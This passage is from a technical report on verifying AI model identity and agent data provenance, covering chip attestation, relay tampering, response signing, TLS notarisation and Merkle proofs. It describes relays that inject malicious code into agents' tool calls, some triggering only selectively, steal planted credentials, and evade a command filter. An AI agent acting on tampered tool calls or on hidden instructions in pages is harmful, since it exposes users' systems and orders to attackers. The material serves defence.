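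The same forgery could disguise one model as another, although that was not its original purpose. The measurement, weight hash and response key are only as trustworthy as the signature on the report, so a provider with a stolen signing key could falsify all three. The provider could also use that one key to sign reports for many machines.

Intel and AMD didn't promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors among those affected. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues add that Intel can't fix the memory encryption on existing chips with a microcode update. Two months before the attack became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur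 had listed protection against devices attached to memory connections among NVIDIA's goals. They excluded "sophisticated physical attacks", but that label is hard to apply to an attack that hobbyists can afford.

Intel has since worked on showing who owns a machine. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A customer could use it to reject a valid report from a machine outside a trusted data centre. The draft recommends a short lifetime for the statement, but Intel's tool for generating these statements sets it to five years by default. Benny_Intel writes in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, that the first release of the tool can only extract machine identities.

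Proof of Cloud, a separate project, uses human witnesses to confirm which provider controls a machine. Both approaches help customers avoid machines controlled by someone they don't trust, but neither repairs the chip.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Server TEEs suit a customer who rents a machine from a cloud company and trusts the company's physical security, but not everyone with access to its software. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that a physical attack inside a major data centre would be hard to hide because the attacker would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and retrieve the data, probably with help.

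None of this protects a customer who suspects the machine's owner. A provider with its own servers can take as long as it likes, doesn't have to get past any guards, and saves money on every answer it serves from a cheaper model. For a busy service, $1,000 would be a trivial expense. An ownership statement naming that provider would confirm only that the company the customer suspects has the machine.

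The evidence is much stronger if the provider rents its servers from an independent cloud company, because forging a report from those servers would require that company's help or a break-in. But the customer also has to know that the report came from the cloud company's servers. The Ritual engineer found that Google's TDX reports carried no Google signature tying them to its data centres, so anyone could run Google's published firmware at home on an Intel machine and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft's Azure supplied such a signature, but its hardware measurement covered Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's operating system.

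Attestation on a provider's own servers can expose an accidental change of model or a substitution by an employee who controls only the software. But a determined provider could get around it, so a customer with serious doubts should also test the answers independently.

### What a buyer should check

A provider that advertises "confidential AI" may supply only some of this evidence, so the pump buyer should check the following points before relying on it.

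1. Get the expected measurements from a source other than the machine under test. NVIDIA runs a service that supplies reference values for its GPUs. A mismatch needs investigating but doesn't prove cheating. NVIDIA has warned that a legitimate memory repair on some Hopper GPUs changes their measurements and can make attestation fail.
2. Ask for a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program. Without one, the buyer can confirm that the expected program ran but can't connect it to code that an auditor has read. The Ritual engineer found that Google published its firmware as a finished program, without the source.
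3. Find out where the weight hash appears, which files it covers and who, apart from the provider, has matched it to the advertised model.
4. Check that the report and the answer belong to the same session. Phala's gateway, a relay that itself runs in a TEE, lets customers restrict a request to a particular verified connection and rejects the request if that connection is unavailable. Its receipts include hashes of the request and response. Phala warns that finding the word "verified" in a receipt isn't enough, and that customers must check the signature, the hashes and the gateway's own attestation.
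5. Check whether the chip maker has revoked any certificate behind the report. Intel publishes revocation lists for its platforms, and NVIDIA runs an online service for its GPUs. A stolen key will still pass if nobody has reported the theft.
6. Ask who has physical access to the server, and get evidence of this from someone other than the provider.

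## Protecting a response on its way through a relay

Even if a provider runs the right model on attested hardware, a relay can change the answer before it reaches the customer. TLS doesn't prevent this, because the relay sits at one end of each encrypted connection. When the purchasing agent's host checks the certificate, the check confirms that the host is connected to the intended relay, but not where the relay got the answer.

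Accepting only one exact certificate is a stricter check of the same kind, but it only identifies the relay more firmly and doesn't verify the content, as the blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) explains. The post gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller, which buys from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter. Every company in that chain can read and change the traffic, though the developer chose only the first.

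### What relays have done

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 relays, 28 bought from online sellers and 400 collected free from public communities. They ran an agent in a sandbox, executed every tool call the relays returned and observed the effects. They also exposed planted credentials to the relays, such as keys to their own Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts.

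| What the relay did | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the nine relays that injected code tried to hide the injection. One injected nothing during its first 50 requests, and the other injected code only in certain coding projects where the agent seemed to be running commands without asking for approval. Other relays may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so nine is a minimum for this sample. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and 28 paid relays are too few to show whether paid relays are safer.

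Wu and colleagues found no injected code in 3,332 responses from their 20 relays. This is consistent with the larger study, in which 9 of 428 relays misbehaved. At that rate, a random sample of 20 would include no offender about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent simple, standalone requests and ran none of the returned tool calls, so they may not have triggered a selective attack. Four relays did return tool calls when the request had forbidden them, which the official services never did. Those calls were to a dummy tool, their cause is unknown, and none appeared in the second round.

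An agent carries out a tool call with the permissions its user has granted. A changed call could make a coding agent install the wrong package, or a purchasing agent send an order to the wrong company, while the rest of the answer looks normal. Luo and colleagues altered coding agents' fixes to Django, a web framework, in 60 test runs. The altered fixes failed a hidden security check in 69% of runs, compared with 10.5% for unaltered fixes. About half of the altered fixes still passed the public tests that developers rely on.

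A relay run by an honest operator can still be compromised. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used relay program, and could then read and change everything that passed through affected systems. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the attack to dependency confusion, which tricks software into installing the wrong package. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* instead cites reporting that traces it to a stolen publishing credential.

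Customers can filter suspicious tool calls themselves, but the filter can't compare them with what the model originally sent. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked downloads from unapproved websites and installations of unapproved packages. It stopped every simulated attack and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew how it worked got past it every time.

### Signing what the agent will execute

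Luo and colleagues designed sign-c to let an agent check that a tool call came from the provider. The provider runs a gateway in front of the model, and the customer runs a shim, a small program that handles all the agent's traffic. The gateway signs each response, and the shim checks the signature before the agent acts. Email has a similar system, DKIM, which lets recipients check a sender's signature on a message that other servers have relayed.

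If the signature covered the whole message exactly as sent, the shim would reject traffic from honest relays. These relays often reorder fields, change the spacing or join pieces of a streamed answer. Any of these changes would invalidate the signature, even though they don't affect the meaning.

sign-c therefore signs only what determines the agent's next action. This consists of the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, plus the finish reason, the field for why the output ended. The gateway puts them into a standard form, written κ, that doesn't depend on spacing or field order. It then signs four items together:

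```
b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))
```

Here *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn, *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the response that the agent acts on, and *H* is a hash function. The shim signs outgoing requests the same way, and the gateway checks them.

A relay could also delete the signature and make it look as if the provider never signs. The shim guards against this by pinning, which means storing the provider's public key and a rule that every response on this route must have a signature. It then treats a missing signature as a failure. The key and the rule must reach the customer by a path the relay doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the provider's website or a signed copy of the shim.

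In tests, sign-c rejected all 411 altered coding responses and accepted the unaltered originals. In a separate test of general agent tasks, it accepted all 694 genuine responses. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took.

The researchers got these results on their own gateway, connected to one popular relay program. They found no errors in 694 responses, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The test covered only changes in spacing and field order. It did not include relays that reassemble streamed answers or convert between providers' formats, where false rejections seem more likely.

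### Checking the purchasing agent's response

So far the purchasing agent has written its recommendation as ordinary text, which sign-c doesn't sign. Suppose the company instead has the agent submit its recommendation through a tool called `recommend_supplier`. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

1. The model recommends Alder Pumps. The gateway puts the tool call into standard form:

```
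id:            call_3
name:          recommend_supplier
arguments:     {"quantity": 40, "supplier": "Alder Pumps"}
finish reason: tool_use
```

2. The gateway hashes this, adds the other three items and signs the result with the provider's private key:

```
b = (session pumps-17, turn 3, request 4be1…, response 9c02…)
signature = Sign(private key, b)
```

3. The relay forwards the response. Its software happens to put `supplier` before `quantity`.
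4. The shim works out *b* for itself. It knows the session and turn, hashes the request it sent, then puts the tool call it received into standard form and hashes that. The new field order makes no difference, so it also gets `9c02…`.
5. The shim checks the signature against *b* with the pinned public key. The check succeeds, and the agent files the recommendation.

Suppose the relay changes `Alder Pumps` to `Birch Pumps`. The shim gets a different response hash, say `e75a…`, which doesn't match the signed `9c02…`. It rejects the response before the agent can act and reports that someone changed the tool call. If the relay also replaced the hash in *b*, the signature would no longer match *b*, and the relay couldn't make a new one without the private key.

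| What else the relay might do | What the shim finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the signature | The pinned rule requires one | Rejected |
| Resend the signed response from turn 2 | The turn number is wrong | Rejected |
| Rewrite the sentence explaining the choice | Nothing, because the text is unsigned | Accepted |
| Change the `model` field from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Nothing, if both models share a key | Accepted |

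The last row matters for the company's first question, which model answered. sign-c leaves identity fields unsigned and relies on the pinned key to expose a switch, so the provider would need a separate key for each model. Liu and colleagues propose signing the model's name along with the tool call, which would protect the name directly.

Signing also wouldn't have stopped the 17 relays that used planted credentials, because a relay reads the request before the provider has a response to sign. An optional layer in sign-c encrypts the message body between the shim and the gateway, leaving only fields such as the model name readable. This encryption should also expose changes to the text, but unlike a signature, it wouldn't give the company evidence to show a third party.

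### Sealing the relay

Relay operators can protect traffic without waiting for providers to act. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* introduces AEGIS, a relay that handles unencrypted messages only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), while the rest of its software runs on the operator's ordinary server. A request passes through AEGIS as follows.

1. The operator publishes the source code of the part that runs in the TEE and records its measurement in a public log. The customer reviews the code, rebuilds it and pins the resulting measurement.
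2. A small program beside the agent asks the TEE for a fresh attestation report. It sends the request only if the report matches the pinned measurement and the current connection.
3. The TEE asks the operator's server which provider and account to use. The server replies with a provider's name and a credential, but it can't supply a network address. The TEE looks up the address in a fixed list that the measurement covers.
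4. The TEE sends the message to the provider unchanged over TLS and returns the response unchanged. It marks a streamed answer as complete only if the provider finished it.
5. The operator's server receives token counts for billing, but never the prompt or the answer.

Because the operator's server can't read the messages, it can't rewrite tool calls or collect credentials from prompts. The protected part has 851 lines of code, which makes a review practical. The researchers planted ten flaws in separate copies of the code. The coding agent Claude Code found all ten, and OpenAI's Codex found eight. One of the two flaws Codex missed would have let the operator control the model name in the request, so a customer shouldn't rely on a single automated review.

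AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code took 3.7 milliseconds outside the TEE, so the protection accounted for about 2 milliseconds. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes, because the TEE has to encrypt and move every byte.

The hardware risks covered earlier still apply, but the prototype runs in Amazon's cloud, where the relay's operator can't physically access the machine. The operator can also see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns that this can be enough to reconstruct some of a streamed answer.

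AEGIS protects the message but doesn't prove which model answered. The operator still picks the account and can pick any provider on the fixed list. If that provider is another relay, such as OpenRouter, the same problem arises again there. The purchasing agent's request for Fable 5 would reach the chosen provider unchanged, but the company would have to trust that provider to run Fable 5. The company also couldn't prove the answer's origin to anyone else later, because AEGIS ties its evidence to the live connection and produces no signed receipt.

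*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a relay's choice of model. It covers relays that find past questions similar to the new one and pick from the models linked to those questions. The relay commits to its private index of questions, and an independent auditor approves the index. The relay then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the index allowed the chosen model. A second proof shows that the relay added only approved text to the request, and the provider signs the request it processed and its response.

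The first proof took 21.92 seconds on average and the second 4.24 seconds, but the system added only 4.08 seconds (14%) to each turn, presumably because much of the proving happens while the model is answering. Choosing the model once per conversation cut the added time to 0.11 seconds per turn. These proofs show that the relay followed its rules, but the customer still has to trust the provider's signature to identify which model ran.

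### Signing the whole exchange

AEX, Guan's proposal, covers the text of an answer as well as its tool calls. The provider adds an `attestation` field to its normal response, containing a signature that ties the whole response to the request. If the response includes the model's name and token counts, the signature covers those too. AEX puts the data into a standard form before hashing, so changes in spacing or field order don't invalidate the signature.

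Streaming makes a response harder to protect because the answer arrives in pieces, called chunks, and a relay can mislead the customer by withholding some chunks without altering the rest. Suppose the model writes that Alder Pumps has the lowest price, then adds that it often delivers late. If the relay cut the answer after the first sentence, the customer would receive genuine but misleading advice.

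AEX links the chunks in a chain of hashes:

```
chain_0 = H(request)
chain_i = H(chain_{i−1}, H(i, chunk_i))
```

Each value depends on every earlier chunk and its position, so changing, removing or reordering a chunk changes the final value, which the provider signs. If the stream ends without that signature, the customer's software reports that the answer is incomplete. The provider can also sign checkpoints. If the relay cuts the stream after one, the customer knows that the text up to the last checkpoint is genuine and that the answer is incomplete.

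Some changes are legitimate, such as when the company's own gateway adds a tracking number to requests or removes personal data from answers. AEX handles changes to requests in two ways. The customer can choose which fields the signature covers, and can list fields that must stay absent so that nobody can add them unnoticed. A trusted intermediary that makes other changes signs a receipt containing hashes of the request before and after its edit. The customer's software checks that these receipts form an unbroken chain from the original request to the one the provider processed.

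Edits to answers need receipts too, even if the edit only joins two chunks. A receipt shows who made a change but not whether it was fair, and the customer may never see the original. Checkpoints apply only to the provider's original stream, so an agent that receives an edited stream has to wait for the final signature before it acts on any tool call. AEGIS protects each chunk as it arrives.

Guan has tested AEX only in a simulated setup, so it is unknown how often real relays would break its signatures. If most relays rearrange chunks without issuing receipts, AEX would reject many legitimate answers, a problem sign-c avoids by signing less.

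### Choosing a signature scheme

sign-c uses Ed25519 by default, the scheme that AEX requires. The December joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't establish that Ed25519 is unsafe, but it is a good reason to build a new signing system on a post-quantum standard such as ML-DSA.

Ed25519's speed is a poor reason to keep it. Luo and colleagues measured 57 microseconds per Ed25519 signature, 56 times faster than RSA-3072, one of the stopgaps Valsorda recommends. But signing responses with RSA-3072 would raise sign-c's total delay to only about 6 milliseconds, less than 0.04% of the typical answer time.

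Signature size matters more. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420. Luo and colleagues suggest that providers put the signature in a response header, where the larger size could be a problem because many web servers limit the size of headers. AEX puts it in the body, where there is more room. Pinning also makes a later change harder, because every customer's shim would need a new key.

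### Who has to adopt what

| Defence | Provider | Relay | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c | Signs tool calls and publishes a key | Passes the signature on | Installs the shim with the pinned key |
| AEGIS | Nothing | Runs the TEE and publishes its code | Checks the code and installs the local program |
| AEX | Signs responses and publishes a key | Signs receipts for any edits | Installs checking software and decides whose signatures to trust |
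| VeriRouter | Signs responses and publishes a key | Commits to its rules and proves it followed them | Checks the proofs, the signature and the auditor's approval |

No major model provider appears to sign its responses yet. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found none that did. The October revision of *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* still said that providers had yet to ship signed responses, and in November Wu and colleagues reported that the relay services they tested didn't support them.

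A delay of a few milliseconds per response is too small to explain this. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that a workable defence has to suit the incentives of users, relays and providers. It proposes combining existing tools in phases that each benefit adopters immediately, so that nobody has to wait for the whole industry to take part. The paper's trial version works with LiteLLM.

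Providers have mixed incentives to sign responses. A signature would let a provider show that a bad answer sold under its name wasn't its own. But many relays resell access in places where the provider has chosen not to sell, and signatures would help those resellers prove that their product is genuine. A signed answer could also be used as evidence against the provider in a dispute. Both are plausible reasons to delay signing, though no provider has given them publicly.

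An honest relay has a clearer reason to act, because AEGIS would distinguish it from relays that only promise to behave. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires no change by the provider. It has the agent and the relay share control of the TLS connection to the provider, but it assumes that the relay follows the protocol.

sign-c needs only one provider and one customer to begin. Once the customer has pinned the provider's key, a relay must either pass on genuine tool calls or visibly fail. The pump buyer could therefore ask its provider for signed responses when it negotiates a contract, and ask for the signature to cover the model's name and the text as well as the tool calls. Meanwhile, the safest option is to call the provider directly. If the company has to use a relay, it should keep passwords and keys out of anything the agent sends, and have an employee approve each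 order against the supplier's own records.

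## Proving where an agent's outside data came from

Even if the provider signs the recommendation, the model may have based it on a page that the host made up. When the purchasing agent's host fetches Alder Pumps' product page over TLS, it can verify that the page came from Alder's server, but it can't prove this to the company.

TLS protects the page with a key that both ends of the connection share. The server uses the key to calculate a tag for each piece of text, and the host repeats the calculation to check that nobody changed the text on the way. But the host can also use the key to make new tags. It could change "delivery in six weeks" to "delivery in two weeks", calculate the matching tag and give the company a transcript that looks genuine. The server signs a temporary key when the connection opens, but it doesn't sign the page.

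TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* compares such a transcript to a screenshot of a bank balance, which anyone could have edited. No later calculation can prove the transcript is genuine, so either the website has to sign the page or somebody else has to witness the connection while it is open.

### What each method asks of the website

A signature from the website is the simplest evidence. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a server sign chosen parts of a response. If Alder used it, the company would need only Alder's public key to verify the signature on a page, even years later. It would also have to check what the signature covers. If the signature covers the text but not the web address or the date, the host could pass off last year's page, or the page for a different pump, as the one the agent requested.

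Signing works only if each website takes part, and a supplier gains little by making it easier for others to hold it to its promises. *DECO* (2019) introduced a method that works with any website running standard TLS and needs no help from the server. *πCreds* (2026) describes two families of such methods. In the first, which started with the Town Crier system, a TEE fetches the page and attests to what it received. In the second, which started with DECO and is known as TLS notarisation, web proofs or zkTLS, an independent notary takes part in the host's connection and signs a record of it.

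| Method | What the website must do | Whom the company must trust, besides the website |
|---|---|---|
| Signed pages or responses | Sign them and publish a key | Whoever vouches for the key |
| TLS notarisation, joint mode | Nothing | The notary |
| TLS notarisation, proxy mode | Accept a connection from the notary's address | The notary and the network between it and the website |
| TEE proxy | Accept a connection from the proxy's address | The chip maker, the proxy's code and whoever has physical access |

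A TEE proxy is fast but handles all data in readable form, including any login. The payment service Peer recently switched from notarisation to a TEE in Amazon's cloud, which cut the time for each check from about 30 seconds to under one. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) concedes that the change made false payment records harder to forge, but objects that users' logins now pass through someone else's hardware. TLSNotary, a competitor, admits that it isn't neutral. The objection is sound for bank accounts but hardly matters for a public page about pumps.

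The agent's own software can also sign tool results, but this gives the company much weaker proof. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the software that carries out tool calls hashes each input and output, adds the time, and authenticates the record with a secret key. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a record of a call that never happened. But the host does have it, and with this method (HMAC), as with TLS tags, anyone who can check a record can also forge one. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, instead sends tool calls through a signing service that the agent can't control. The recipient marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and treats a result reported only by the agent's own process as merely the agent's claim. The company would still need someone other than the host to run the signing service.

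### How TLS notarisation works

The idea dates from 2013, when a developer proposed on a Bitcoin forum that people could use their bank's TLS connection to prove they had sent a payment. That proposal became TLSNotary, an open-source project that a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation now develops. TLSNotary's *Introduction* describes its default mode, which the purchasing agent's host would use to prove what Alder's page contained, as follows.

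1. The host connects to Alder's website and works through the TLS handshake jointly with the notary. They use multi-party computation (MPC), which lets two parties calculate a result from secrets that neither reveals to the other. Alder's server sends its certificate and sees what looks like one ordinary visitor.
2. The handshake leaves each of them with one share of the session key. Suppose the key is 1011. The host might hold 1101 and the notary 0110, and writing a 1 wherever the two shares differ gives back 1011. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, so the host can't make a valid tag by itself.
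3. The two encrypt the request together, and the server returns the encrypted page. The notary learns the time and the length of the messages, but not the text or which website sent it.
4. The notary signs commitments to the data and to the server's identity. The record is now fixed, so the host can read the page with the complete key but can no longer forge it.
5. The host decides what to show the company. It could hide a password in the request and reveal the rest, with a zero-knowledge proof that the revealed text matches the commitments.
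6. The company checks the notary's signature, this proof, and the server's certificate.

The joint calculation requires the host to send a lot of data. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative in which the notary forwards the encrypted traffic between the host and the website. The host has the whole key from the start, but it can't change what the notary has already recorded. The host then proves, without revealing the key, that the key fits both the handshake and the server's tags. The new weakness is that an attacker who controls the network between the notary and the website could redirect the connection to an impostor.

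TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response, partly hidden from the verifier.

| Host's connection | Joint mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 5G mobile | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

A product page is usually much longer than 2 KB, but because it is public, the host can reveal the whole response. It can then hand over the key for that direction of the connection instead of proving the text piece by piece. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) reports that the total time with this method stayed almost the same for responses from 1 KB to 51 KB. Hiding even one byte of a 51 KB response added about three seconds.

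TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't notarise data from a website that accepts only the newer TLS 1.3. In May 2026 the roadmap of PSE, the lab behind the project, listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused. TLSNotary's original method stopped working after an earlier upgrade, when websites moved to TLS 1.2. The software reached its first beta release in November 2026.

### If the notary and the host collude

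Together, the notary and the host hold the whole key. They could open a real connection to Alder's server, collect its certificate and signature, and then forge any page they liked. The notary's signature would be valid and every check would pass. The company therefore has to trust that the notary did not help the host, and no zero-knowledge proof can remove the need for that trust.

The company can avoid trusting another witness by running the notary itself, but it would have to be online whenever the agent fetched a page. The evidence would also convince only the company. In a dispute over late deliveries, Alder could reply that the company and its hosting firm had invented the page together.

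To convince others, the company needs a notary they also trust. It could also require matching attestations from, say, three of five independent notaries, so that the host would have to corrupt three of them. According to TLSNotary, splitting one notary's role among several parties isn't practical yet, so each notary has to witness its own session. Prices or stock levels may change between sessions, so the company would have to decide which differences matter.

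Running the notary inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) makes it harder for the notary's operator to cheat, and the notary still can't read the page. In a test by Grigor and colleagues, 32 notarised messages took 152 seconds with the TEE and 136 without it.

### From single pages to a whole run

A notarised page shows that Alder published the text, but not that the model received it. *VET Your Agent* links the page to the model's input by requiring a proof for every step of the agent's run.

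Verification starts with an agent identity document, which lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. For a notarised service, it gives the web address, the notary's public key, the protocol version, and hashes of two small programs. One program turns the agent's input into a web request, and the other extracts the result from the response. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so a host that changed any of these entries would be running a different agent.

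To check the recommendation, the company first verifies the notarised exchanges with Alder, the magazine and the model provider. It then runs the listed programs to confirm that each request and result has the right form. Finally, it checks that the steps fit together, including that the text extracted from Alder's page matches the text in the next request to the model. A host that notarised the real page but gave the model an edited copy would fail this last check.

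Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent called VeriTrade to try this out. It fetches cryptocurrency prices and data from a prediction market, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade, and publishes a proof with each decision. The market data is public, so VeriTrade gets it through a TEE proxy. It notarises the model calls because they contain an access key and possibly private instructions. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the proxy.

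The researchers say the overhead of notarisation is typically under three times a direct call. In their measurements for one short message, it depended on the model and the length of the conversation.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 seconds | 1.02× | 1.16× | 1.93× |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 seconds | 1.05× | 1.51× | 3.35× |
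| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 seconds | 1.09× | 1.37× | 3.67× |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 seconds | 1.18× | 1.77× | 6.70× |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 seconds | 1.00× | 1.77× | 7.89× |

By the 32nd message, four of the five models were over the limit, because each request repeats the whole conversation and gives the notary more to process. Averaged over all 32 messages, however, Haiku took about 2.3 times as long as a direct call, which fits the claim. Summarising older parts of the conversation would limit the slowdown.

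The test also used fast connections between data centres, so the process would be slower from an ordinary office. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* forecasts that the host would upload about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for each KB it sends and 40 KB for each KB it receives. At those rates, fetching a 50 KB product page with a 1 KB request means uploading about 37 MB. Sending the same page to the model in a notarised request means uploading more than 500 MB. An agent that reads long pages should therefore extract the relevant passages first, using a program listed in its identity document.

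### Which provider answered

The same proof also helps the company check which model answered. If the host calls Anthropic directly, the notarised transcript shows that Anthropic's server sent the response, including the `model` field and the list of attempts, so the host can't replace `claude-opus-4-8` with `claude-fable-5`. The company still has to trust Anthropic to name the model correctly.

If the host uses a relay, ordinary notarisation shows only what the relay's server sent. TrustedARI lets the agent verify what the provider sent. The agent and the relay share control of the connection to the provider, and the agent checks the provider's certificate itself. The agent supplies the prompt and the relay supplies the access key for the provider's service, and neither sees the other's part. Li and colleagues report that building a request this way added 0.19 seconds. The relay can't read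 the answer, so the agent gives it a zero-knowledge proof of the number of tokens to bill.

To check the provider as well, the company would need a proof of the model's computation. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines such a proof with evidence about tools. It proves every stage of the model's run, from reading the tokens to choosing the next one. It also ties each tool result either to a notarised web connection or to a proof that a particular program produced it. A provider that substituted a model or made up a search result could not complete the proof unless it colluded with the notary.

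zkAgent proves a whole transcript in one pass instead of producing a separate proof for each token. For one real coding-assistant run, proving took 99.74 seconds and checking took 0.28 seconds. Wang and colleagues give no model size with that result. Their speed benchmark used GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, and took 0.40 seconds per token for a transcript of 512 tokens. Neither figure is a guide to what a proof would cost for a model like Fable 5.

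### Private document stores

An agent may also read documents that never appeared on a website. Suppose the purchasing agent searches the company's own supplier files, which the hosting firm stores. The company can fix the contents of that collection with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the documents into a single hash called the root. Anyone who has the root can check that a document belongs to the collection without seeing the other documents.

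Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a small number as the hash of each of four documents. The combined hash of *x* and *y* is the remainder when 2*x* + 3*y* is divided by 97. This toy rule would be easy to cheat, unlike a real hash function.

```
A  Price list            12
B  Delivery records      45
C  Catalogue             31
D  Inspection reports    68

AB   = 2 × 12 + 3 × 45 = 159, remainder 62
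CD   = 2 × 31 + 3 × 68 = 266, remainder 72
root = 2 × 62 + 3 × 72 = 340, remainder 49
```

The company calculates the root, 49, and saves it before uploading the files. Later the agent quotes the delivery records. To prove that the records belong to the collection, the host supplies document B, the hash of A (12) and the combined hash CD (72). The company hashes B to get 45, combines 12 and 45 to get 62, then combines 62 and 72 to get 49. This matches the root it saved, so the document is genuine.

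If the host had altered the delivery records, their hash might be 46. The company would then get 65 in the first step and 55 in the second, and would know that something was wrong.

The proof stays short as the collection grows, because each extra hash doubles the number of documents it can cover. For a collection of a million documents, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the common hash length of 32 bytes. Most search tools return passages instead of whole documents, so each passage should have its own place in the tree, stored with the document's title and date. The root has to come from someone other than the host, because the host could otherwise build a new tree that includes a forged document.

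### Proving that the search left nothing out

The host can mislead the agent without forging anything. Suppose the agent asks for the two documents most relevant to whether Alder is reliable, and the search software scores them like this:

| Document | Relevance |
|---|---|
| B, Delivery records | 0.82 |
| D, Inspection reports | 0.78 |
| A, Price list | 0.41 |
| C, Catalogue | 0.35 |

An honest host returns B and D, but a dishonest one could hide the inspection reports by returning B and A, each with a valid Merkle proof. Those proofs show that both documents are in the collection, but not that they were the best matches.

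For an exact lookup, the company can detect an omission by keeping the documents sorted. If the tree lists suppliers alphabetically and the host proves that Alder and Birch are next to each other, the tree has no entry for Beech, which would fall between them. The company has to check once that the list is sorted.

Searches by meaning have no such order. The software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. If it returns two passages, the host has to prove that none of the others is closer. That takes two comparisons in a collection of four passages but 999,998 in a collection of a million, and each comparison involves hundreds of multiplications. The host also has to prove that it calculated the embeddings with the agreed model.

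Large search systems avoid comparing the question with every passage. They might sort a million passages into 1,000 groups and search only the 10 groups closest to the question. If the groups are equal in size, a proof would then have to cover about 11,000 comparisons: 1,000 to choose the groups and 10,000 within them. This kind of search sometimes misses the best match even when the host is honest, so the proof can show that the host followed the agreed procedure but not that it found the best passages. VeriRouter takes a similar approach with its index of past questions.

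The pump buyer has cheaper options. It could keep a copy of its files and rerun a random sample of searches, which would soon expose a host that often hid documents. It could also require the search program to run in a TEE on an independent cloud company's servers and to load only files that match the root.

None of this works for the open web, because nobody can commit to all of it. The host can notarise a search engine's results page, which shows the company which results the agent could have opened but didn't, but the company still can't tell which pages the search engine left out.

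### When authentic data misleads

An old page can mislead as much as a forged one, and Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET doesn't stop a host from reusing an old proof, such as one from before Alder raised its prices. They suggest adding trusted timestamps, or numbers from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. A signed record that contains today's number can't have been made before today. Even then, the website may have served an outdated copy of its own page.

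A website can also show different visitors different pages. Prices may depend on the country or on whether the customer has logged in, and some sites block or mislead visitors that look automated. In proxy mode and with a TEE proxy, the connection comes from the intermediary's address, often in a data centre, so the notarised page may differ from what an ordinary customer would see. Joint mode uses the host's own address, which solves the problem only if the host isn't in a data centre too. For an important purchase, the company could have several people in different places notarise the page and compare the results.

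The host can also leave out sources. It could notarise ten product pages and give the agent only the five that favour Alder. If the company runs the notary, it can count the sessions and ask about any that are missing from the trace. But the host can still look at pages without the notary first and then choose which ones to notarise.

Finally, an authentic page can contain a false delivery time or hidden instructions for the agent, and notarisation would preserve either exactly. The page may also have had no effect on the recommendation.

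## Finding which supplied material changed the answer

A notarised copy of Alder's product page proves what the page contained, but the model might have recommended Alder without the page. Context attribution means estimating which parts of the supplied material changed the answer.

### Support and cause

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that cause a model to make it. Suppose Alder's page promises delivery six weeks after payment clears, and the agent writes that the pumps will arrive six weeks after the order. The page caused this claim but doesn't support it. If the model had instead learned Alder's delivery terms in training, the page could support a correct claim without having caused it. A reader who follows the citation would catch the delivery error in the first case, but wouldn't discover in the second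 that the claim came from training.

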